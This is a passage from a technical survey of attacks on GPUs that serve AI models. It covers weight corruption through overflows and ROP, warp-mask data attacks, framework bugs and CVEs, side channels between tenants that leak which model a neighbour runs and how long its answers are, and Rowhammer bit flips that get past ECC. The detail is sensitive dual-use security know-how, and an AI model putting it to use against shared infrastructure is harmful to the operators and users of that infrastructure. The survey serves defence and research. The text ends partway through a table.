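The ROP version differs in the second step. The return address points to a gadget that writes one register to memory, and the chain repeats this gadget with the address of a different weight each time. The attacker controls where each write goes but not the value it writes. If the stack is too small for all the repetitions, the attacker sends more requests.

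Guo and colleagues attacked four image classifiers by changing only the weights in the first layer. In the table, "chosen" means code injection, where the attacker sets the new values, and "unchosen" means ROP. The percentages in the headings are shares of the first layer's weights.

| Model and test | Accuracy before | 10% chosen | 100% chosen | 10% unchosen | 100% unchosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
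| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 87.37% | 10.00% | 10.00% | 87.14% | 10.83% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 83.56% | 13.46% | 9.66% | 74.90% | 10.00% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K | 84.97% | 58.21% | 44.35% | 84.93% | 65.33% |
| ViT, ImageNet-1K | 93.64% | 0.09% | 0.09% | 92.78% | 88.54% |

When the attacker set a tenth of the first layer's weights to chosen values, ResNet-18 and ViT did no better than random guessing, which would score 10% on CIFAR-10, with its ten categories, and 0.1% on ImageNet-1K, with its thousand. When the attacker could not choose the values, changing the same share of weights lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in three of the models and by about nine points in VGG-19.

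The difference comes from the size of the numbers written. Most weights in a neural network are close to zero. The injected code wrote a large number, which overwhelms the contributions of the other weights and distorts the signal passed to every later layer. The ROP gadget wrote whatever its register happened to contain, a small number close to the original weights. A different value in that register could have done far more damage.

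The weak ROP result is therefore little evidence of ROP's limits. The larger set of gadgets that Roels and colleagues found includes some that load registers from the stack, where the attacker's data sits, so an attacker could probably choose the value as well as the address. Roels and colleagues did not repeat the attack on a model.

Guo and colleagues also tested three small language models, Flan-T5-Small, Base and Large, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Code injection again reduced them to random guessing. ROP lowered the largest model's score from 42.0% to 35.0% when it overwrote the whole first layer, and the smallest model's from 29.5% to 28.2%. Guessing would score about 25%, so an attack could not lower these models' scores by much.

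All these tests measured sabotage. An operator would probably notice a classifier that suddenly guesses at random, and could restore it by reloading the weights from disk. A subtler attacker might want the model to give a wrong answer only to certain inputs. Code injection allows this because it can write any value to any weight, but the attacker would first have to work out which weights to change. Guo and colleagues did not try such a targeted attack.

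### Attacks that leave the program's path alone

In a data-only attack, the attacker changes data in memory without taking control of a thread. An overflow from one global buffer can overwrite the weights directly if the attacker controls how far past the buffer's end it writes.

*Gerrymandering the Warp* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies a GPU-specific version of this kind of attack. In CUDA, the threads of a warp can compute a joint result, for example by voting or adding up their values. Suppose each thread checks one record, and the GPU kernel accepts the batch only if every thread votes yes. Some threads may have no record to check, so the program keeps a 32-bit mask that marks which threads' votes count. If an attacker clears the bit of the one thread whose record failed, the vote passes and the kernel accepts the bad batch.

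The same attack works on other data that threads use to make a joint decision. An attacker can change the value a thread contributes, change which thread acts for the group, or swap the data after the program has checked it. Santos-Grueiro wrote 102 test cases covering these variants and ran them on an RTX 4070 Laptop GPU. The altered data produced a wrong result in every case. Because the cases were designed to be vulnerable, the results show that the attack works but not how common the weakness is.

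The false data can come from a memory error or from a well-formed request that contains false information. In one set of tests, the false data came from an overflow, and all 55 attack runs gave a wrong result. In another, a small program imitated the filter of a retrieval system, which scores candidate items and admits those above a threshold. A corrupted mask included a value that should not have counted, which raised one bad candidate's score from 0.50 to 2.48, enough for admission. The filter accepted 12 of 16 requests that it should have rejected. When the program recalculated which values were valid, it accepted none of them.

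These attacks corrupt the decisions made by the code around a model and leave its weights unchanged. They are hard to detect. NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer reported no errors in 21 checks of attacked programs, because every access was within bounds.

Santos-Grueiro also scanned 1,946 files from eight public CUDA projects for code that might have this weakness. The scan flagged 264 places. Santos-Grueiro checked 100 of them by hand, and 45 matched the pattern. A match warrants review but does not establish a vulnerability, because an attacker may be unable to influence the data. In one project, though, a setting that any caller could supply reached a joint operation and produced wrong output. Santos-Grueiro reported this to the developers and did not name the project.

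### Do real AI frameworks contain such bugs?

The main objection to the weight attack is that it needed a planted bug. Guo and colleagues knew of no overflow in PyTorch or any similar framework and left the search to others. Earlier automated testing of AI frameworks had found crashes and wrong results in their GPU code, but no memory error that an attacker could exploit.

Most bugs in GPU code would not let an outsider alter a model. To do that, the outsider's request has to trigger a bug that writes to memory, since a faulty read can leak data but not change it. The attacker also needs some control over where the write lands, and the server has to keep running afterwards, because a server that crashes and restarts loads a fresh copy of the weights. Counts of bugs found usually mix bugs that meet these conditions with many that don't.

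#### Benchmark programs

The older count that Guo and colleagues cite comes from Erb, Collins and Greathouse (2017). They examined 175 GPU programs from 16 benchmark suites and found 13 buffer overflows in seven of them (4 per cent). Some of the overflows closely resembled the bug that Guo and colleagues later planted. The count is a minimum, because the method relies on canaries around each buffer, which miss faulty reads and writes that jump over them.

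A tool that monitors a program as it runs also misses errors that the test inputs don't trigger. In *Chasing Elusive Memory Bugs in GPU Programs*, Ghosh, Nayak and colleagues (2026) therefore analysed source code without running it. Their tool extracts the formulas that set the size of each buffer and calculate each position the program accesses. It then uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of equations, to check whether any input could put the position outside the buffer.

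In 20 test programs, the tool found 45 errors that Compute Sanitizer had missed. Ghosh and colleagues had planted 15 of these, and the other 30 were real and previously unreported. One fluid simulation accounted for 19. The simulation always starts 256 threads per block, and each thread reads one element of an array whose size depends on the user's settings. With the smallest settings, the array has 24 elements, so most of the threads read past its end.

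All 30 real errors were in six benchmark programs for tasks such as graph processing and solving equations. The sample also included some AI code. Three functions from Kaldi, a speech-recognition toolkit, had no errors, and a function from llm.c, a small program for training language models, had only planted ones.

Singh and colleagues used fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs and records what goes wrong. Their tool, CuFuzz, translates CUDA programs into CPU programs so that it can use mature CPU tools for detecting errors. They fuzzed 14 benchmark programs for 12 hours each and reported 122 "security vulnerabilities".

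That label is too broad for the 122 findings, of which 67 were programs that hung, 40 were crashes in the host code and only 15 were crashes in GPU kernels. Several of the host crashes were errors that a program raised when it could not interpret its settings. One fault, a division by zero that appeared in seven of the programs, was in CuFuzz itself. The GPU findings do include real out-of-bounds writes in programs for matrix multiplication, graph search and other tasks. Singh and colleagues argue that attackers could exploit such errors, but they did not build an attack.

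#### PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle

The most direct evidence on AI frameworks comes from *GPU-Fuzz* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which tested operators, the building blocks of neural networks, such as convolution and pooling. For each operator, the researchers wrote down the rules its settings must obey, then used a solver to generate unusual but valid combinations. They ran these on an H100, a Hopper card, and used Compute Sanitizer to detect errors. Two of the researchers, Guo and Zhang, had also worked on the 2024 weight attack.

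They found 13 new bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle, a framework from the Chinese company Baidu. Six caused an error message or a failed launch without a reported memory violation. The other seven were faulty memory accesses, two reads and five writes. All five writes were in PyTorch, and four were silent, so the program kept running without reporting an error. PyTorch's developers had confirmed four of the five when the paper appeared.

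One of these writes occurs in transposed convolution, an operation that enlarges an image or a similar grid of numbers. PyTorch calculates the number of elements as a 64-bit integer, then copies it into a 32-bit one. If the number is too large to fit, the copy loses its upper bits. PyTorch then uses this wrong number to decide how many threads to start, and some of them write outside the buffer.

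Triggering this bug took extreme settings, including a stride of 200, where typical models use 1 or 2. The stride is the step by which the operation moves across its output. The model's designer sets the stride, so someone who only sends prompts or images to a finished model cannot change it. The bug is a more realistic danger on a platform that runs models its customers upload, because an attacker can design the model they upload. Li and colleagues did not build an exploit or test whether the stray writes could reach another model's weights.

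| Source | What they tested | Total findings | Memory errors or crashes in GPU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erb, Collins and Greathouse | 175 benchmark programs | 13 | 13 overflows |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 20 test programs | 30, excluding planted errors | 30 out-of-bounds accesses |
| Singh and colleagues | 14 benchmark programs | 122 | 15 crashes |
| Li and colleagues | 3 AI frameworks | 13 | 7 faulty accesses, 5 of them writes |

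The objection is therefore weaker than it was in 2024. A major AI framework has contained GPU bugs that silently write to the wrong memory, so the planted bug was a realistic kind of error. But the attack also needs a bug that an attacker can trigger and control through an ordinary request, and none of these studies demonstrated one in an AI framework.

#### Flaws in serving software

Public vulnerability records include flaws in model-serving software that requests can trigger. Several are in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-54234* describes one in which vLLM could select a token number just past the end of the model's vocabulary. Later code turned this number into −1, a check on the GPU rejected it, and the whole service stopped. An attacker could use this flaw to take the service down, but the check prevented the GPU from using the invalid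 number to access memory it shouldn't.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-53923* (2026) describes another flaw, which leaks data. A GPU kernel that expands compressed weights could lose part of a number in the same way as PyTorch's transposed convolution. When that happened, the kernel filled only part of its output buffer, and the rest still held old data from GPU memory, possibly from other users' requests. OSV's *CVE-2026-53923* lists 0.23.1rc0 as the first fixed version.

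A third flaw allowed writes on vLLM servers that accept prompts as embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts text. NVD's *CVE-2025-62164*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, reports that a malformed embedding could cause an out-of-bounds write, which could crash the server or possibly let an attacker run code on it. The first fix only turned off embedding input by default. NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026) reports that servers with the feature on remained exposed until version 0.13.0, and that an attacker might be able to choose where to write and what to write there. Anyone who could run code inside the serving program could change the model's weights through ordinary CUDA calls, without a bug in any GPU kernel.

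The record closest to the weight attack concerns TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running trained models. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-24188* (2026) describes an out-of-bounds write that an attacker could trigger over a network, without logging in, in versions before 10.16.1. It gives the likely effect as "data tampering", rates the severity 8.2 out of 10, and lists no known exploitation. The record does not specify whether the write lands in GPU or host memory, or whether it could reach a model's weights.

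## Can one user of a shared GPU read another's data?

A program on a shared NVIDIA GPU cannot read another program's memory with ordinary instructions, because each program has its own page table. To read that memory directly, an attacker would first have to alter the page tables, for example by flipping bits in the memory chips. But some data can leak even when the page tables work correctly and the victim's program has no bugs. GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm have left one program's data in on-chip memory, where the next program could read it, and researchers used this to reconstruct a language model's answers. On NVIDIA GPUs, users have worked out from timing alone which model another user was running and how long its answers were.

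### Four ways to share a GPU

NVIDIA GPUs use time-slicing by default. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) explain in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* that a scheduler on the card gives each program the whole GPU for a short turn, then moves on to the next. On the three GeForce RTX cards they tested, a turn lasted at most about 2.1 milliseconds.

A small program leaves much of the GPU idle during its turn, so NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several CUDA programs run at the same time. On cards older than Volta, these programs shared one address space, but since Volta each has had its own.

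Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which NVIDIA introduced with the A100 in 2020, divides the hardware itself. It can split one data-centre card into as many as seven instances. According to *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026), each instance gets its own SMs, portion of the L2 cache, memory controllers and DRAM channels.

Virtual GPU software (vGPU) gives each virtual machine what looks like its own GPU, with its own copy of the driver. The virtual machines share the physical card, either by taking turns on it or by each having a MIG instance.

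| Mode | Who runs when | Address space | Caches | Memory bandwidth | Physical memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | One program at a time | Separate | Shared | All of it, in turn | One pool, divided page by page |
| MPS | Several programs at once | Separate since Volta | Shared | Shared | One pool, divided page by page |
| MIG | All instances at once | Separate | Own part of the L2 cache | Own channels | Own fixed part |
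| vGPU with time-slicing | One virtual machine at a time | Separate, with own driver | Shared | All of it, in turn | Own fixed part |
| vGPU on MIG | All virtual machines at once | Separate, with own driver | Own part of the L2 cache | Own channels | Own fixed part |

Even MIG does not fully divide the GPU's translation lookaside buffer (TLB), among other parts. The TLB caches recent address translations so that the GPU doesn't have to walk the page table at every access. According to *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024), MIG divides the first two of the TLB's three levels, but on Ampere cards all instances share the third.

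### Data left in on-chip memory

Shared memory, the scratchpad on each SM, keeps its contents until something overwrites them. When a GPU kernel finishes, the next kernel on that SM uses the same scratchpad, and it may belong to another user. If neither the hardware nor the driver clears the scratchpad first, the new kernel can read what the old one left. Page tables do not prevent this, because they control access to device and host memory, not to the scratchpad.

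*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) tested for this leak on 11 devices from seven makers. The name comes from OpenCL, a programming framework that runs on many makers' GPUs. OpenCL's "local memory" is what CUDA calls shared memory, while CUDA's "local memory" is per-thread storage in DRAM. One program filled the scratchpads with a known value. A second program, the listener, read its scratchpads without writing to them first and checked for that value. The listener's GPU code can be under ten lines long and needs no special privileges.

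The listener found the value on devices from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 compute units, AMD's equivalent of SMs, with 64 kilobytes of scratchpad each, so each run of the listener captured about 5.5 megabytes. The researchers then used the listener on a language model with 7 billion parameters and 33 layers. One capture per layer adds up to about 181 megabytes per query.

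To turn these captures into text, the attacker first identifies the model. Around 80 of the 181 megabytes are weights, which is enough to recognise a public model and download a complete copy. The attacker then looks for the model's last layer, which multiplies a 128-megabyte table of weights by a 4-kilobyte list of numbers. The table is in the downloaded copy, and the list is in the captures. The list fits entirely in a scratchpad, and the researchers could recognise it because it had zeros on either side. Multiplying the table by the list gives the next token (a word or part of a word) of the victim's answer.

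The reconstructed answers were easy to follow, though some words were missing, repeated or wrong. But the researchers had made the attack easier by modifying the victim's copy of llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models. They replaced its routine for the last step with one that keeps the whole list in the scratchpad. They argue that well-optimised GPU code normally does this, and that a more complicated attack would work on the original routine, but they did not demonstrate one. The attack also requires the victim to be using a public model.

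#### Fixes from the GPU makers

Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024), the announcement by the security company where Sorensen and Khlaaf worked, dates the effort to warn GPU makers to September 2023. Sorensen and Khlaaf give the position on 1 February 2024:

| Maker | Result of the tests | Fix or response by February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Leaked on two Radeon cards and a Ryzen processor with a built-in GPU | No fix yet; AMD was considering mitigations |
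| Apple | Leaked on an iPhone 12 Pro, an iPad Air and an M2 MacBook Air | Fixed in A17 and M3 chips and on the iPad; the MacBook still leaked |
| Qualcomm | Leaked on two phones | New firmware fixed some devices |
| Imagination | No leak on the phone tested, but Google found leaks on others | Fixed in driver software from December 2023 |
| Arm | Some non-zero values, which Arm attributed to other causes | Arm said its devices were not affected |
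| Intel | No leak | No reply |
| NVIDIA | No leak | NVIDIA said its devices were not affected |

Whether an AMD card or an older Apple device still leaks data therefore depends on which fixes its maker has released since, and owners who share these devices should check.

Sorensen and Khlaaf tested one NVIDIA GPU, an RTX 4070, through two programming frameworks and found only zeros. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, also reported no leak on NVIDIA devices. Earlier researchers had found such leaks on NVIDIA GPUs, including virtualised ones, and Sorensen and Khlaaf suggest that this research led NVIDIA to fix them.

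Clearing memory protects a user's data only if no other program can run between the computation and the clearing. One open-source driver for AMD GPUs cleared the scratchpad after each computation, but it used a separate GPU kernel to do so. An attacker's program waiting in the queue could run between the two kernels and read the data.

Developers can also make their own GPU kernels erase the scratchpad before they finish. This is difficult because the code that uses the scratchpad is often deep inside a mathematics library, and a compiler may remove the erasing instructions as unnecessary. Clearing memory between programs also doesn't protect users who share one program. For example, the vLLM flaw CVE-2026-53923 could leak one user's data to another through a half-filled buffer inside a single server.

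### How timing gives a neighbour away

A side channel reveals information through a physical effect of a computation, such as how long something takes. When an attacker's program shares a cache with a neighbour's, the attacker can fill part of the cache with their own data, wait, and then time how long it takes to read the data back. A slow read means the neighbour's data has pushed the attacker's out, so the neighbour must have used that part of the cache. The same method works on a TLB. On a shared link, such as the one between the GPU and the host, the attacker's transfers slow down whenever the neighbour is using it.

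In each case the attacker learns when the neighbour was active, and sometimes which part of the hardware it used, but never reads the data itself. To interpret the timings, attackers usually record many runs of known models beforehand and train a classifier on them. The classifier can identify the neighbour's model only if it was trained on that model.

Many papers also report a covert channel, in which two cooperating programs signal to each other by slowing each other down. This shows that information can pass between the programs, but spying on a program that isn't cooperating is harder.

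#### Time-slicing

Kim and colleagues built a side channel from the timing of these turns. Their attacking program runs an empty loop that takes 2.5 milliseconds, slightly longer than one turn. The scheduler interrupts the loop, gives the victim a turn and then lets the loop finish, so the attacker's measured time includes the victim's turn. If the victim runs for 0.5 milliseconds, the attacker measures about 3.2 milliseconds, made up of 2.5 for the loop, 0.5 for the victim and 0.2 for overhead.

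Training a model produces a repeating pattern of long and short turns. The researchers recorded these patterns for 20 image-recognition models and tried to tell which one a victim was training. The average F1 score, which combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of real cases the attacker finds, was 94.4% on an RTX 2080 Ti, an RTX 3080 and an RTX 4090. Guessing at random would score about 5%. The score fell to about 86% when a fixed number of other programs also ran on the card, and to as low as 50% when that number varied widely.

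This attack identifies a network's design from a set of known ones. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes an earlier attack, Leaky DNN (2020), which inferred the types and order of a network's layers from delays when the GPU switched between programs. This information would help an attacker copy a private design, though they would still lack the weights.

MPS lets CUDA programs run without taking turns with each other, but they still take turns with graphics programs. With MPS on, Kim and colleagues could still identify, about 94% of the time, which of 200 websites a victim had opened in Chrome. They did not test the attack against AI models.

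#### Multi-Instance GPU

MIG stops one instance from pushing another's data out of the L2 cache, and Gu and colleagues confirmed this on an H100. But they found that memory barriers, requests that make earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin, still affect the whole cache. Launching a GPU kernel triggers a barrier, which slightly delays a particular type of load in every other instance. An attacker who keeps timing such loads can tell when another instance launches a kernel.

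A language model launches thousands of kernels to answer one prompt, and their timing depends on the model's design. From three-second traces, Gu and colleagues identified which of 20 language models another user was running, with an F1 score of 94.3%. They could also tell when the model stopped processing the prompt and began generating its answer. Because the model generates one token at a time, the duration of this second phase reveals the answer's length. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens from GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model, they inferred the exact number of tokens with 97.4% accuracy.

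These results depend on the victim handling one prompt at a time. If a server processes several together, the attacker can see the answer lengths but can't match them to prompts. Gu and colleagues argue that people who rent a fraction of a GPU often do run one prompt at a time. The attack worked on two Hopper cards, the H100 and H200. It failed on the older A30 and A100, where launching a GPU kernel does not trigger the barrier.

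Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found a different leak between MIG instances on the GH200, which combines a GPU and a CPU. The hardware counts how often the GPU reads each region of host memory. After 256 reads, it notifies the driver, which moves the page to GPU memory. All the instances share the counters and the driver, so the attacker's own pages take longer to move when a neighbour keeps the driver busy.

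The best classifier used these delays to identify which of 20 small language models a neighbour was running, with an F1 score of 93.7%. Accuracy fell to 72% when the researchers trained a classifier on one cloud provider's machine and tested it on another's, which is probably closer to what a real attacker could expect. They also estimated how many tokens Gemma 3 1B had processed, with an average error of 4.6. To detect the end of an answer, they relied on a burst of activity when the victim's program shut down. A server that keeps its model loaded would not produce this burst after every request.

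NVIDIA told the researchers that it did not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted customers do not share NVLink, its high-speed link between processors. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack does not require a shared link. NVIDIA's first point is stronger, since a model's name and an approximate token count are much less sensitive than the text. But the same delays also showed which of 25 standard CPU programs a neighbour was running, with a score of about 89%, even though the neighbour was not using the GPU.

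*Veiled Pathways* had already reported several other leaks between MIG instances in 2024. They ran through the parts of the GPU outside its compute cores, including the memory.

#### Virtual GPUs and separate GPUs

A virtual GPU gives each customer a separate driver, but customers still share hardware. Jin and colleagues used the TLB to spy on one virtual machine from another. They targeted a game and a web browser, so the attack's accuracy on AI models is unknown. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite another study, *MIGraine*, in which page faults leaked information between MIG instances even when each belonged to a different virtual GPU.

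Renting a whole GPU helps, but customers with separate GPUs in one server may still share the host's memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on language models configured to keep part of their data in host memory. The attacker, on another GPU, repeatedly timed reads from their own part of the host's memory. Those reads slowed down while the victim's model was writing an answer.

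The duration of the slowdown ranked answers by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99, across five models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. An attacker could also use it to tell whether a model had refused a request, because some models' refusals are much shorter than their other answers. Accuracy was 95.5% at best, averaged over refusals and answers. Learning that a model refused reveals more than learning an answer's length, because a refusal suggests that the user asked for something forbidden.

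The full attack worked on only about two thirds of new victim processes. It also failed against a more realistic server running vLLM with LMCache, an add-on that stores intermediate results outside the GPU, because the attack needs a steady flow of writes to host memory and that server wrote in short bursts. A model that keeps all its data in GPU memory would give the attacker even less to measure.

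Linked GPUs also share the connection between them. *NVBleed* (2025) found that traffic over one such connection, NVLink, leaks information between GPUs on two older data-centre cards, the P100 and V100.

#### Recovering the words

None of the side channels described so far reveals the text of a prompt or an answer. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer by attacking mixture-of-experts models, which are divided into many small networks called experts and use only a few for each token. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, for example, uses 6 of the 64 experts in each layer. The choice depends on the token, so an attacker who knows which experts ran can often work out the token.

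On an RTX A6000, the researchers pushed the victim's entries out of the TLB, let the model produce one token, and then timed a read from each expert's weights. A fast read meant the model had just used that expert. To study prompts, they used NVIDIA's performance counters, which record how many threads each expert runs. In tests on CPUs and GPUs, they inferred private details in made-up health records with 99.8% success and recovered 92.8% of the tokens in the models' answers.

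An ordinary user sharing a GPU would struggle to repeat this. The TLB attack appears to work only if the attacker can read the same copy of the weights as the victim, and separate page tables normally prevent that. The other attack needs access to the performance counters. Ding and colleagues say this requires no administrator rights, but Gu and colleagues report that the profiling tool usually requires special privileges and that secure sites turn it off.

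An attacker may find it easier to get the text through the CPU. *I Know What You Said* (2025) describes how an attacker on the same CPU can use its cache to recover a model's input and output tokens, even when a GPU runs the model. The order of the input tokens is lost because the model processes them together. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) describes a similar weakness. The table that turns token numbers into text usually sits on the CPU, and the software looks up each token there as soon as the model produces it. Dividing the GPU more strictly between users would not stop either attack.

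### Which leaks can makers remove?

Clearing the GPU's scratchpads between programs completely fixes the LeftoverLocals defect, and users can go on sharing the card. It does not remove side channels, which arise because two users compete for the same hardware, at the same time or in turn. A maker can close a particular channel by giving each user a separate part of that hardware, and users can sometimes hide their activity in noise.

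| Leak | What the users share | What would stop or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| LeftoverLocals | Scratchpads that nobody clears | Clearing them before another program can run |
| Length of turns (Kim and colleagues) | The GPU's time | Running users side by side on separate SMs |
| Memory barriers (Gu and colleagues) | Requests that reach the whole L2 cache | Extra barriers as noise, or fewer and longer GPU kernels |
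| Page-moving delays (Nazaraliyev and colleagues) | Access counters and the driver | Separate counters and a separate driver for each instance |
| Host-memory delays (Song and colleagues) | The host's memory controller | A different memory controller for each user |

These remedies have drawbacks. To add noise on a MIG card, the victim would have to rent a second instance just to issue random barriers, since barriers in the victim's own instance would slow the model down. Merging many short GPU kernels into a few long ones takes a lot of engineering, and it may be impossible when the code comes from NVIDIA's closed libraries. Turning off the IOMMU made Song and colleagues' signal disappear, but it would also remove the limit on which host memory a GPU can reach. Their better option was to put users on different memory controllers, which cut the delay from hundreds of nanoseconds to less than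 one, but this requires a server with more than one controller and a scheduler that takes the controllers into account.

Closing the known channels might still leave others, since researchers have kept finding shared parts that MIG's designers did not divide. Even a security feature can become a channel. In *Not so Refreshing*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built side channels from refresh management, a GDDR memory feature meant to prevent bit flips.

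## Can an attacker flip bits in GPU memory?

An attacker can flip bits in the GDDR6 memory of at least some NVIDIA GPUs by running an ordinary CUDA program. This technique, called Rowhammer, doesn't need a bug in the victim's software. Page tables don't stop it either, because the attacker only accesses their own memory, in a pattern that disturbs the electric charge in neighbouring cells, which may hold another user's data. In 2025 researchers flipped eight bits this way on one card, and NVIDIA recommended error correction as the defence. In 2026 a much stronger version of the attack defeated that error correction. Attempts to flip bits on GPUs with HBM, the memory in most data-centre AI accelerators, have failed, but researchers have flipped bits in HBM2 chips outside a GPU.

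### How reading one row changes another

A DRAM cell stores a bit as a small electric charge. The cells are arranged in rows, and thousands of rows make up a bank. Before the GPU can read from a row, the memory chip has to activate it, which copies the whole row into a buffer that all the rows in the bank share. Further reads from that row come from the buffer. To read a different row in the same bank, the chip must close the first row and activate the other.

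The charge leaks away over time, so the chip has to refresh every row regularly. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that with GDDR6, the GPU's memory controller sends a refresh command at least every 1.9 microseconds. Each command restores some of the rows, and refreshing every row takes about 17,000 commands over 32 milliseconds.

Activating a row also drains a little charge from the rows beside it. In normal use, the next refresh restores the charge. But if a program activates the same row many thousands of times between refreshes, a weak cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that the chip reads the wrong value. The refresh then writes that wrong value back, and the error stays until a program overwrites the cell.

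Researchers call the row that the attacker activates the "aggressor" and the row that loses charge the "victim". An attacker can hammer on one side of the victim or on both, and hammering both sides drains it faster. The attacker cannot choose which cells are weak, because that depends on small differences in manufacturing. They first have to hammer their own memory to find bits that flip, then get the data they want to corrupt placed over one of those bits.

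### Target row refresh

Since DDR4, the generation of main memory before DDR5, memory chips have included a defence called target row refresh (TRR). The chip detects rows that a program activates unusually often and gives the neighbouring rows an extra refresh before any bits flip.

The chip can track only a few rows at a time, so attackers fill the tracker with decoys by activating many other rows in the same bank along with the real aggressor. The chip then often refreshes the neighbours of a decoy and misses the real victim. However, each decoy activation leaves time for one fewer activation of the aggressor before the victim's next regular refresh.

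### Error-correcting code

An error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits, calculated from the data, that let the memory system detect and correct some errors. NVIDIA's workstation GPUs offer an ECC called SECDED, short for "single-error correction, double-error detection".

The simplest code with these properties stores every bit four times, so each group of four should be either 0000 or 1111. When the system reads anything else, it picks the valid pattern that differs in the fewest bits. Suppose the stored pattern is 0000.

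| Flipped bits | Pattern read | What the system does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | Changes it to 0000, one bit away | Correct data |
| 2 | 0011 | Reports an error, since 0000 and 1111 are equally close | No data, but a warning |
| 3 | 0111 | Changes it to 1111, one bit away | Wrong data and no warning |

With three flips, error correction changes the data to the wrong value. Real codes need far fewer extra bits but work on the same principle. Any two valid patterns differ in at least four bits, so three flips can leave the data one bit away from a wrong but valid pattern, and the correction then flips that last bit.

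A real code also protects a larger piece of data at once. *GPUThor* assumes that NVIDIA's workstation cards apply ECC to 16 bytes at a time. Two flips therefore defeat the correction only if they land in the same 16 bytes.

### Why GPUs seemed safe

Researchers flipped bits in CPU memory more than ten years before anyone did so on a GPU. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) gives several reasons why GPUs looked like harder targets.

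NVIDIA does not publish how a GPU distributes addresses among banks and rows, so an attacker doesn't know which addresses are neighbours. A memory access can also take up to four times as long on a GPU as on a CPU, so an attacker has time for fewer activations. GDDR6 refreshes its rows every 32 milliseconds, compared with the usual 64 for DDR4, which halves the time an attacker has to drain a cell. The defences inside the chips are secret too. Researchers studying a CPU can take out a memory module and test it on its own, but, as the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* points out, the memory on a graphics card is soldered in place and hard to inspect.

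The researchers overcame all of these obstacles. They worked out the layout by timing memory accesses, since alternating between two addresses is slower when they are in different rows of the same bank. They compensated for the slow response by hammering from many threads and warps at once, and they used decoy rows to get past the chips' built-in defence.

### GPUHammer and the top bit of a weight

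The GPUHammer attack produced the first Rowhammer bit flips on a discrete GPU, an RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory and ECC turned off. Lin and colleagues found eight flips across four memory banks and used them to damage image-recognition models belonging to another user who was taking turns with the attacker on the same card. One model's accuracy fell from 80% to below 1%.

A single flip can do so much harm because of how computers store fractions. A common format for model weights uses 16 bits: one for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for a fraction. The value is

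(1 + fraction) × 2<sup>exponent − 15</sup>

A weight of 0.5 has a fraction of 0 and an exponent of 14, since 2<sup>14 − 15</sup> = 2<sup>−1</sup> = 0.5. In binary, 14 is 01110. If the first of these five bits flips, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2<sup>30 − 15</sup> = 32,768, which is 65,536 times its original value.

Most other bits matter much less than the top exponent bit. A flip in the highest fraction bit would change 0.5 to 0.75, which would barely affect a large network's output. The top exponent bit is also easy to target, because it is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, which covers almost all weights. An attacker therefore needs a memory cell that flips from 0 to 1 and a way to place any one of the model's important weights so that its top exponent bit is stored in that cell. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, has eight exponent bits, and flipping the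 top one turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>.

One weight this large distorts a model in the same way as the large numbers that Guo and colleagues wrote over a tenth of a layer, but an attacker can produce it with a single bit flip instead of a buffer overflow.

Lin and colleagues found only eight flips, and none on an RTX 3080 or an A100 with HBM. All eight were single-bit flips, which ECC corrects, so turning on ECC fully stopped the published attack at the time.

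### More flips from the same memory

Several teams improved on GPUHammer in 2026. GDDRHammer hammered victim rows from both sides, surveyed 25 GPUs, and reported an average of 129 flips per bank. Two other attacks, GeForge and GPUBreach, produced only a few flips per bank on the A6000. All three used their flips to corrupt the GPU's page tables and take over the host computer, though ECC still stopped them when enabled.

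These attacks activated aggressors and decoys at about the same rate. On CPUs, attackers had already started activating aggressors more often than decoys, and an attack called Blacksmith had reached 550,000 flips per gigabyte of DDR4. GeForge had tried a similar approach on a GPU without success. Lin and colleagues think it failed because the GPU's memory system merges repeated requests for the same row, which turns the attacker's many requests into only a few activations.

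### GPUThor

For GPUThor, the Toronto researchers worked out when the GPU merges requests, so that they could make each request cause a separate activation. They also found that TRR acted at only about one in 72 refresh commands on the Ampere cards they tested, whereas earlier GPU attacks had assumed that it could act at every one. That leaves gaps of about 137 microseconds in which the chip gives no extra refreshes. An attacker who knows the schedule can hammer hard during most of each gap and needs the decoys mainly around the time when the chip checks for aggressors.

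GPUHammer activated each aggressor row about once per refresh command, or 17,000 times in 32 milliseconds. GPUThor raised this to about 110,000. The researchers hammered four banks on each of four Ampere-generation workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that each bank took 24 hours. The table compares the results with those of earlier attacks, all with ECC off.

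| Attack | Card | Flips per bank | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
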